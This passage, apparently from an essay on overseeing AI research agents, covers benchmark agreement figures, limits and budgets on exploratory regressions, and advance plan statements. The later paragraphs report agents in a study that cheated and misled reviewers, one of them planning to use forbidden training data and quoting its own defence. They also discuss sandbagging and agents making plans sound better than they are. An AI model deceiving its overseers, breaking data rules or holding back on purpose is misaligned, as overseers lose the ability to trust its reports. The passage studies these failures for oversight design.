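The human figure is also less reassuring than it looks. Researchers' agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It reached 68% after discussion, counting only judgments they felt strongly about. The 77% applies to pairs with a large gap in scores, so closer choices would be harder. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that both they and the models needed more time and resources. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have worked.

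Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for reducing seven kinds of failure in language models. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the main score and passed the tests of general ability. This understates what the 28 researchers could do, because they had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. It seems that even experts can't reliably pick a good approach in advance, at least on problems where an agent can try hundreds of methods and get a score for each.

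An overseer should therefore put less weight on whether the whole plan sounds promising and more on narrower, checkable questions, such as whether the timing measurement holds up when another person repeats it and whether the two-core test would fail if the mechanism were wrong. A language model may help find gaps in the statement, but its approval shouldn't replace the test.

### What the limits cost

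Tight limits bring back the problem that regressions are meant to solve. A 5-point limit on the loss would rule out the restructured program immediately, and a ten-experiment deadline would stop a good plan that needs fifteen. Fork-and-flush has the same weakness when it compares branches before a slow one has time to recover. But with limits of 40 points and 200 experiments, an agent could drift for most of a day without breaking any rule.

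The overseer can more easily decide how much to risk than set the right limits in advance, which is impossible because nobody knows how deep the drop will be. An overseer who can spare twenty experiments should offer twenty, even if the agent says it needs thirty, unless the agent can split the work and show a useful result after the first twenty. If many good plans fail just short of their deadlines, the overseer has a reason to relax the limits for later regressions.

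Checking also takes effort. In one of the chip-design trials, Zhu and colleagues examined 16 human interventions, 4 of which cut back reviews or other procedures that had got in the way of research. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-5.2, when encouraged to write tests, produced about 20% more output but solved no more problems. They applied strict standards to finished results and left exploratory steps alone. A five-line advance statement is probably enough for a small regression when the incumbent is safely stored, but a regression in a program that people are using needs more.

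An agent can also make a written plan sound better than it is. In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 8 of those the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer. One agent planned to include forbidden training data and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight reached the top three in its run, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

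The advance statement doesn't rule out sandbagging either, since a sandbagging agent can meet every requirement in it. The limits cap the resources each attempt can use, but the overseer still needs other tests to find out whether the agent was holding back. Capping the share of the total budget that can go to regressions also helps, because otherwise an agent could waste twenty experiments on each of ten well-written plans without exceeding any limit.
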